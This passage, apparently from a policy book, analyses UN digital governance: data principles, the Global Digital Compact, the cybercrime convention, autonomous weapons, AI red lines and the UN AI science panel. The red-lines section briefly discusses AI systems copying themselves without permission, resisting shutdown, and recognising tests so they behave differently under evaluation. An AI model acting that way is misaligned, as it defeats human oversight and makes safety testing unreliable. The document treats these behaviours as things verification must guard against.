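The CSTD secretariat's *Overview of data principles* (2025) compiles principles from existing texts. Digital Watch notes that consent, transparency, accountability and human rights recur most noticeably. The Partnership wants the group to also support "contestability", the ability of people, communities and states to challenge a breach and obtain a remedy, perhaps even in another country. Claire Melamed of the Partnership is one of the group's two vice-chairs, so the idea has an influential supporter, but members have not necessarily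 accepted it.

The report is due by the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026 and runs until September 2027. In April 2026 the parent commission heard an update from the Chair and put another progress report on the agenda for April 2027, according to CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). The working group then scheduled meetings for June, September and November. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) describes the November meeting as one of a series "aimed at preparing the progress report". It is unclear whether members finished there, so the drafts remain the best guide to what they will recommend. A report considered by the commission in April 2027 would still meet the deadline.

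The final disagreements are equally uncertain. The first dispute, over whether universal principles should exist at all, is the most likely to end in a Chair's note, because neither side can concede without giving up its main aim.

### Principles from the UN agencies and the AI Advisory Body

The UN's own officials agreed faster. The heads of its agencies meet as the Chief Executives Board, chaired by the Secretary-General. In late 2024, before the working group had met, they endorsed proposed goals and principles for international data governance, organised around value, trust and equity. Agreement is easier for agency heads because they have no national law or domestic industry to defend, but it is also less significant because they have no authority over governments.

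An older set of UN principles, from 2018, is easier to enforce because it covers only how UN organisations handle personal data. They must specify why they are collecting the data and keep it no longer than that purpose requires. An agency can write these requirements into its staff rules and discipline employees who ignore them.

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Advisory Body), a separate group of experts appointed by Guterres, proposed a global AI data framework in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report suggested that UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, could start work on it. The framework would define common terms and principles for training data and set standards for recording its provenance. It would also promote data trusts (bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it comes from), marketplaces for anonymised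 data, and model agreements for sharing data across borders.

This proposal is narrower than the Global Data Compact and probably more useful. UNCITRAL has long written model laws that countries can copy and adapt. A hospital in Kisumu could use a model agreement as soon as it was published, even if no government had endorsed the principles behind it. But the AI Advisory Body's final report came out only three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which contains no such framework. Provenance is now on the working group's agenda, and UNCITRAL is an observer.

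### A phone company in an epidemic

During an outbreak of a new respiratory virus, a health ministry might ask a mobile phone company where its customers have been travelling. Such data could be valuable. A 2012 study by Amy Wesolowski and colleagues used a year of records from nearly 15 million Kenyan phone subscribers to map how travellers carried malaria around the country. Counts of journeys between districts are enough for work like this, but some ministries will ask for the movements of individuals, and removing the names would not make those records anonymous.

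The table compares what the draft principles imply with the EU's Data Act as adopted in 2023. The Data Act lets public bodies demand data from companies in an emergency.

| Question | Draft principles | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must share? | Unclear. Consent points to asking each customer first, while public benefit points to an order | A company that holds the data, once a public body shows an exceptional need |
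| With whom? | Whoever needs the data for the stated purpose | The public body that asked, which may pass data to non-profit researchers and statistical offices |
| For how long? | As long as the purpose requires | As long as the purpose requires. The request must state how long the use will last |
| With what remedy? | Someone must be accountable, but the principle names no court or penalty | The company has five working days to object, and a national authority handles disputes |

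The principles work best on the third question, where even the EU's legislators did not set a fixed limit. They conflict on the first question. If the ministry needed every customer's consent, it might get data mainly from people who trust the government, and their travel may differ from everyone else's. Most privacy laws therefore allow some uses for public health without consent. The main policy decision is how wide to make that exception, which a principle of consent does not settle.

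Governments made very different decisions about location data during COVID-19. South Korean law allowed health officials to obtain individual patients' location records from phone companies without the patients' consent. The European Commission asked phone companies for anonymised counts. Each could have defended its choice as transparent, accountable and consistent with human rights.

The lack of a remedy is the most serious gap. Singapore's government assured users of its TraceTogether app that it would use their data only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain this data for criminal investigations, under a general law that predated the app. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime. An ordinary statute had overridden the government's stated purpose limitation, and a similar statement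 in a UN report would not have stopped the police either.

The draft principles would also give a neighbouring country no right to the data, even if the virus crossed the border every day. The Advisory Board's network of data first responders would have handled this better than any list of principles. A phone company that joined could have agreed before the epidemic to send daily counts to both ministries and to delete them after, say, ninety days. Companies could still have chosen not to join.

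### Can general principles reconcile conflicting laws?

The epidemic illustrates the general objection that principles this broad permit opposite policies. One government can cite privacy and security to forbid hospitals from sending records abroad, while another can cite trusted data flows and shared benefits to forbid such bans. Both could sign the same UN text without changing their domestic policies, and the group's consensus rule encourages wording that allows this.

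History partly supports the objection. In 1980 the OECD adopted eight voluntary privacy principles, including purpose specification, security and accountability. They were influential, and Australia, for example, based its Privacy Act of 1988 on them. The United States and West Germany also accepted them, but 46 years later lawyers are still arguing over whether European personal data is safe in America. Broad principles can help a country write its first privacy law, but they have been much less successful at bringing two established systems together.

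Supporters of the working group can reply that systems built on different philosophies can still exchange data. Weather services are the best example. Governments that agree on little else send each other temperature and pressure readings around the clock, because no country can forecast its weather from its own observations alone. Under a 2021 policy of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), members must exchange a core set of data free of charge, while the exchange of other data is only recommended. A UN fund helps poor countries pay for the stations they need to take part. WMO (2026) reports that members agreed in November 2026 to tighten the standards and oversight for the exchange.

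The reply is right about weather data, but weather data is unusually easy to share, because a pressure reading reveals nothing about anyone's private life and every country gains from the others' readings. Pathogen data is harder to share, although it too is a narrow category with an obvious common use. Countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and their genetic sequences. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the World Health Organization (WHO), at least half of that as a donation. Governments are still negotiating how this would work and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The countries that supply samples want firm promises of medicine in return,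 which a common file format does not provide.

Limited agreement can also favour whoever writes it. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) points out that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, while everyone else pays to adapt. Schoemaker works at the UN University centre that drafted the Advisory Board's report, and so has some stake in a larger UN role, but the point holds regardless. If American and European companies set the format for health records, a Kenyan hospital may have to rebuild its database before it can sell or share any data.

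The working group would probably achieve more with a few narrow documents than with a long list of principles. For phone data, it could recommend a standard form for emergency requests that states the purpose, the recipients, the deletion date and the authority that hears complaints. It could also recommend a minimum number of people that any published count must include. Members could agree on the form even if they disagreed about whether data belongs to individuals, companies or the state. A government could still demand individual location records under its own law, but it would have to depart openly from the form.

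## Voluntary agreements and binding treaties on digital technology

The Global Digital Compact does not legally bind any government, and neither would a standard form for emergency data requests. Supporters of voluntary texts expect governments to follow them anyway, mostly for reasons other than legal enforcement, while others want treaties. Governments have concluded a cybercrime treaty at the UN and have discussed one on autonomous weapons for years. Both cases show how much a binding text can be weakened before it becomes law.

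### How soft law is supposed to change behaviour

Voluntary agreements can give governments common definitions. The OECD revised its non-binding definition of an AI system in 2023, and the next year the EU used nearly the same wording to define the central term of its AI Act, under which companies can be fined.

Regular reporting influences officials. A ministry that has to publish its progress every few years must first find out what it has done, and the people who write the report gain a reason to press their colleagues. This effect is probably small when nobody reads the reports.

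Governments' reputations matter more to whether they follow voluntary rules when somebody checks their compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that sets standards against money laundering, makes recommendations that no treaty backs. But its members evaluate each other's laws, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country was put on the list. Governments often change their laws to get off it.

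Governments can also use a voluntary text to try out rules before putting them in a treaty. In 1989 UN agencies started a voluntary procedure under which countries could refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Governments found that it worked reasonably well, and in 1998 they turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. But a voluntary text can also reduce the pressure for a binding law, because a government can point to the text when campaigners ask for one.

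### What a treaty adds

A state cannot use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty that it has ratified and that is in force. Most treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications. Many states then have to pass legislation before their police and courts can apply the rules. When joining a treaty, a state may attach a reservation that excludes or changes a particular duty, unless the treaty forbids reservations.

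Binding treaties vary widely in enforcement, and some include no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors who visit declared stockpiles and factories, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

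### What governments promised in the Compact

The Compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, creating a safe online space that respects human rights, governing data, and governing AI internationally. Under each objective, governments used different verbs for their own actions and for those of everyone else.

In the adopted United Nations text, governments mostly used the word "commit" for their own promises. Many of these commitments have a 2030 deadline, as the Sustainable Development Goals do. They include connecting schools and hospitals, teaching digital skills and developing data standards. The promises on human rights, Internet shutdowns and AI have no deadline. A promise to refrain from something doesn't need one, since it applies at once. But governments also promised to "promote" transparency and human oversight of AI, and nobody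 can show that they are late in doing so without a deadline or a measure of progress.

Governments "call on" companies. They call on social media platforms to give researchers access to data, for instance, and on developers to publish reports that outsiders can audit. This is partly a matter of law, because a declaration by states cannot bind companies. Governments could have promised to legislate on these points, but for the most part they only asked. (One of their own commitments under the second objective is, oddly, to "call on" others to give developing countries technical assistance.)

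Companies, universities and civil society groups may endorse the Compact, and the Secretary-General publishes the endorsements. Endorsement is voluntary and involves no inspection, so a company gains some good publicity at little risk.

All of the Compact's commitments apply only to the non-military domain, and governments will carry them out while "respecting national policies and priorities". A government that ignores a commitment can therefore say it had other priorities, without claiming to have left the agreement.

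### How the first draft became the final text

The diplomats who led the negotiations began with a "zero draft" in April 2024. The table compares that draft with the text governments adopted five months later.

| Subject | Zero draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband | Below 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | "Accessible to the widest section of the population" |
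| Internet speed | At least 10 megabits per second for everyone | "Sufficient speeds" |
| Basic digital skills | 80% of women and men | "As many as possible" |
| Scientific panel on AI | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | No schedule |
| Fund for AI in development | $100 million target at launch in 2025 | A request for voluntary financing options |
| Review of the Compact | Every two years | One meeting, in 2027–28 |

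The broadband clause became harder to check during the negotiations. If the poorest 40% of a country's people earn $100 a month on average, the zero draft would have required a subscription for less than $2. Anyone with a price list and a household survey could have checked compliance. Under the adopted wording, a government can still say it is aiming for the widest section of the population even if the cheapest subscription costs $10. The price, speed and skills targets were still in the United Nations revision of May 2024, so negotiators removed them over the summer.

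Governments weakened some parts of the text and strengthened others. They added hospitals to the promise to connect schools, and replaced a vague invitation to develop data definitions with a request to the working group on data, which has a deadline. The change to the clause on shutdowns is harder to judge. In the zero draft, governments would have promised to refrain from shutdowns and to make any restrictions lawful, necessary and proportionate. The adopted clause drops those tests and adds a promise to refrain from "measures that target Internet access". It reads as stricter, but it gives judges and journalists fewer criteria for assessing a government's claim to an exception.

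### What has happened since

Governments have best kept their promises to set up institutions, which the General Assembly can do by itself. They have created the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the working group on data, and the UN has turned the office of its technology envoy into a permanent office for digital and emerging technologies.

The promises that depend on national governments look worse. In the Compact, governments aimed to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the Internet. The ITU estimated that 2.2 billion were still offline in 2025, but it had revised its 2024 figure down to 2.3 billion, so much of the apparent improvement comes from better statistics. If about 100 million people go online each year, connecting the rest will take more than twenty years. The number of people offline was already falling before the Compact, and nobody has shown that the Compact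 made it fall faster.

Tanzania cut off the Internet during its election in October 2025, a year after governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact not to impose shutdowns. The Compact has no complaint procedure or penalties. One case does not prove that the promise has had no effect, since nobody can count the shutdowns that governments considered and dropped.

A fuller assessment is due at the review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General will write a progress report for the review, which will have to cover activity more than results because there are so few numerical targets.

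### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN's most important binding text on digital technology is the Convention against Cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and it will take effect after 40 states have become parties, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires parties to criminalize acts including breaking into computers, intercepting private data, online fraud, distributing child sexual abuse material, and sharing intimate images without consent. Parties must also give their police the power to preserve and seize electronic data, and they must help each other. If a fraudster in one country uses a server in another, investigators can ask for the evidence through a 24-hour network of contact points. The CADE Project's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* lists this network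 among the convention's main innovations.

Human rights criticism of the UN Convention against Cybercrime mainly concerns its rules on sharing electronic evidence. States can request evidence for any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the suspect attacked a computer. Thailand, which has signed the convention, punishes insults to its monarch with up to fifteen years in prison, so Thai police could in principle use it to ask a foreign government for a critic's emails. Critics also object that each state's own law largely determines the safeguards on surveillance, so protection is weakest where people need it most. Security researchers worry that they could be prosecuted for breaking into systems to report flaws in them.

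Defenders can rightly point out that a state may refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. Thailand's request would probably fail in Sweden. It might succeed in a country with a law like Thailand's, although two such governments could cooperate without a UN treaty. The convention's main danger is that it makes this cooperation routine and gives it the UN's approval.

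Russia started the treaty process. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, it asked for a treaty that also covered "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". It got a narrower one, which it plans to ratify with reservations. The compromise may help explain why both China and most EU members have signed.

Signing the UN Convention against Cybercrime demands little of a state, however, and few signatories have ratified it. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 81 signatories up to the end of July 2026, including the EU, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam (*Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). The United States is not on the list. *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026) reports that Indonesia signed in September. In October, a Russian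 prosecution official put the number of signatories at 95, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam.

States can also limit their obligations considerably when they ratify the convention, as the first three ratifications show. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it says contradict Islamic law and its national legislation. It may well punish such acts under its own laws, but other parties cannot hold it to those articles. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. All three have opted out of the clause that allows parties to take each other to the International Court of Justice.

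An older treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, deals with many of the same issues as the UN convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it in 2001 and lets other countries join. The treaty had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The UN convention will add most in countries that have not joined the European one, such as Russia and China.

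States are still arguing over the procedures of the UN Cybercrime Convention. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how civil society groups may take part in the conference that will review it, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). One disputed proposal would restrict references to the situation in specific countries. Under such a rule, a group with evidence that a government had used the convention against journalists would find it hard to present that evidence.

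States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as a new opportunity for Russia's efforts to control information. However, the convention's conference can consider a protocol for adoption only once there are at least 60 parties.

### Rules for states in cyberspace

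The cybercrime convention targets criminals, and only voluntary norms cover governments that hack each other. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven of these norms. Under them, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. States should also report software flaws responsibly, which matters more now that AI systems find large numbers of them.

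The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut power to over 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

The norms have still had some use. When the EU blamed Russia for disabling thousands of satellite modems at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it accused Russia of violating expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Such shared expectations make it easier for governments to condemn an attack together and to justify sanctions. They did not prevent this attack, and an accusation is only as convincing as the evidence of who was responsible, which governments often keep secret.

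In July 2025 states agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent Global Mechanism. It has a plenary meeting every year and separate groups for specific threats and for helping countries build up their defences. States decide by consensus and may discuss whether they need binding obligations. The mechanism has no investigators, so it cannot establish who carried out a cyberattack. Its main advantage is that states no longer have to negotiate a new forum every few years.

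### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995 the parties successfully used the convention to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Armies had little to lose from that ban, but many expect autonomy to decide future wars.

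In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). More than 70 states came to regard the resulting draft as a basis for negotiations, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in the laws of war. The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses under the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understates the progress made but is still a sufficient starting point.

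A review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether to pursue binding rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called the conference "the clearest path available" to such rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

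In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It later became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates saw a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

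The experts on autonomous weapons now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

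Campaigners called the result a failure, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward. The loss of the word "negotiate" matters less than the night's drama suggests, because the General Assembly used "elaborate" when it set up the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, and it could vote if consensus failed. The weapons experts have neither a mandate for a treaty nor the option to vote, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026.

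Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Canada and others did this for landmines in the 1990s, and concluded a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world's states joined, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. In 2025, however, five of Russia's European neighbours, including Finland and Poland, announced that they would leave the treaty because they feared an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure. It could still restrain many armies and make exports harder, but it would not stop the countries most likely to build the weapons first.

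The experts at the UN talks on killer robots had a usable draft, but several of the biggest arms producers did not want binding rules. This opposition was a bigger obstacle than the speed of technological change, although the Brazilian ambassador said after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

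### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, not the UN. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, the same month governments adopted the Compact. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members.

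Parties must ensure that the use of AI by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and allow people to complain when an AI system seriously affects their rights. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention is legally binding, but its requirements are limited. Each state can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks by other means. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties report to a conference that cannot impose fines. Lawyers can cite the convention in ways they cannot cite the Compact, but the two would have much the same effect on a company that trains a dangerous model in a country with a lenient government.

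### Red lines for AI

Some scientists and campaigners want a short list of absolute prohibitions, which they call "red lines", instead of a broad treaty. Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025, before she became a co-chair of the Scientific Panel. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not done so.

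The Call gives examples of red lines but leaves the choice to governments. Some concern uses of AI, such as giving it control over nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, or letting a system impersonate a human. Others concern a system's capabilities or behavior, such as copying itself without permission, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, or preventing humans from switching it off. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed a similar list at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, so the idea has support on both sides of the rivalry between China and the West, at least among researchers.

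Human rights groups would draw the lines differently. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the day after the Global Dialogue ended, wanted to base them on human rights law and the experience of affected communities. They also argued that scale can make a use unacceptable. A million connected cameras with facial recognition may be harmful even though one camera outside a bank is harmless enough. This is a sensible point about surveillance, but someone then has to decide at what scale the harm begins.

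A few red lines already exist in law. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the Internet to build recognition databases. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The presidents of the United States and China also agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

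Checking would require different methods for different lines:

| Red line | How someone could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | Declarations, and perhaps visits by the other side | States hide their command systems from rivals |
| Social scoring | Complaints, court orders, inspection of public databases | The government may be the offender |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Tests before release by experts with security clearance | Users can retrain a model whose files are public |
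| Unauthorised self-copying | Tests in a closed network, and reports of incidents | A rare failure may not show up in tests |
| Training of a forbidden system | Registers of advanced chips, and inspection of large data centres | Better methods need fewer chips |

The number of test runs limits what inspectors can conclude about rare behaviour. Suppose they run a model 1,000 times and it never tries to copy itself. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If people run the model a million times a day under the same conditions, it could still make up to about 3,000 attempts a day. To lower that limit to one attempt a day, inspectors would need about three million runs without an attempt. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful because models can increasingly recognise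 tests.

Testing alone cannot verify compliance with a red line, meaning a rule that no system may ever do a particular thing. A rule about what a developer must do is easier to enforce, because inspectors can establish whether a company ran an agreed test, kept the logs, limited the system's access to outside networks and reported failures. Large training runs are also fairly visible for now, since they occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a town. Red lines would therefore work best as a public statement of what everyone wants to avoid, supported by more ordinary duties on developers.

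### Do treaties achieve what they are meant to?

The case for a treaty depends partly on how well existing treaties work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combines the 82 of higher quality in a statistical analysis.

Researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties in those five fields more effective.

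This is the best broad evidence available, but it has limits. Governments choose which treaties to join, so countries that ratify a human rights convention may differ from those that refuse in ways that no study fully captures. Because the unit of analysis was the study, treaties that researchers study more often count for more. Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect. If a treaty leads manufacturers everywhere to abandon a harmful chemical, countries outside it benefit too, and the measured difference shrinks towards zero. Finally, the finding that enforcement has potential does not prove that adding it to any given treaty would work.

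Still, the pattern makes sense, because a country's partners can lose money when it breaks a trade agreement, and they can respond by restricting access to their markets. If a government tortures its own citizens in breach of a convention, no other country loses money, and few will pay much to punish it.

Some digital agreements resemble trade agreements, while others are closer to human rights treaties. The cybercrime convention works somewhat like a trade agreement, because a state that never answers requests for evidence can expect fewer answers to its own. Promises to respect rights online are more like human rights treaties. An agreement on dangerous AI could resemble either, depending on its design. If it only required governments to supervise their own companies, it would probably fail in the way human rights treaties often do. If it gave countries that accepted inspections easier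 access to advanced chips, a country that cheated could lose that access. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked partly this way, since its parties agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes. A voluntary text like the Compact can create social pressure too, but only if it contains a clear promise and someone measures whether governments keep it, as the money-laundering evaluators do. At the Compact's review, governments could restore the 2% price target for broadband and publish each country's figure without negotiating a treaty.

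## The UN scientific panel on artificial intelligence

Published prices show whether broadband is getting cheaper, but no comparable measure exists for the dangers of AI, so governments need somebody to work out what the research supports. Scientific assessment bodies do this by reading existing studies, judging how strong the evidence is, and telling governments which findings are solid and which are still in dispute. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment bodies founded in 1988. Diplomats and journalists often compare the UN's AI panel with the IPCC.

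### What the climate panel gains from being slow

Governments take part in almost every stage of an IPCC report. They nominate most of the authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. Governments also agree on the outline and comment on drafts. Their delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the authors present and able to reject wording that the full report does not support.

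An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The 2021 volume on the physical science alone had 234 authors, who dealt with some 78,000 review comments. This checking makes serious errors less likely, and governments cannot easily dismiss a summary they have approved.

Governments can still distance themselves from a report after approving its summary. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary by consensus. The approval process can also remove content. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report, complained that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject because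 they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. The full chapter remained intact, but ministers mostly read summaries.

In 2023, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism asked for regular assessments of digital development as a whole, with the IPCC in mind. Governments created a panel for AI only, which the AI Advisory Body had recommended in 2024, according to Fudan University. There are no dedicated UN panels for internet shutdowns, the trade in personal data, or disinformation written by people rather than by AI.

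### Resolution 79/325

The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel on 26 August 2025. Negotiators had worked through a first draft and four revisions since March, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and no state asked for a vote on the result.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

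The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may report, for example, that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, but it may not urge governments to require independent ones. The IPCC follows the same principle but still compares policies and estimates their effects on emissions. The AI panel could do the same, estimating what a testing requirement would achieve without recommending that governments adopt one.

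The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the talks. The United Nations' draft of 4 June, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Compact. In the United Nations revision issued later that month, negotiators applied the word to the resolution itself, and the adopted text limits all the panel's activities to the non-military domain. This boundary is awkward because AI has so many uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid, but the panel may assess only the civilian uses.

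Governments gave the panel little money. The Secretary-General must support it from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may also contribute voluntarily, but their contributions must be public. The donors for the first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel's secretariat wrote in the acknowledgements that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

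The resolution also does not specify how members should settle disagreements or check a draft. In the IPCC, governments agree on such rules. For the AI panel, they could not agree and adopted a vague text out of political expediency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

### Choosing forty people

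More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and Guterres recommended a list of 40 to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

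On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the American reasons for opposing the panel but none from Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Inquirer reports that the delegate also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent way" the members had been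 chosen.

The panel cannot recommend rules, so the complaint about regulation is weak. The complaint about selection is stronger, because UN officials narrowed 2,600 names to 40 and governments voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. It abstained because it could not reject one candidate without rejecting the other 39.

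The supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to make capacity-building in poorer countries a core issue. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### How the members wrote the July report

The panel first met in March and had to report in July. Its members divided into seven working groups, on AI science; applications such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management. Each member ranked the groups and could read every other group's drafts. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team that met weekly. Altogether the panel held more than 60 online meetings.

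Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to UN Transcripts. They called it preliminary and are to consult a wider group of outside experts later. The haste may explain why two chapters disagree about the effect of deepfakes on elections.

Neither governments nor the UN approved the text. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch and called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer is the safer guide, but readers cannot tell which findings members doubted, or how many members doubted them. IPCC reports give a level of confidence for each main finding, and the AI panel could do the same without involving governments.

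Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who need to agree will drop the most alarming claims. That is plausible, but they will also drop the most reassuring claims, so a consensus report is a poor guide to how concerned its best-informed member is.

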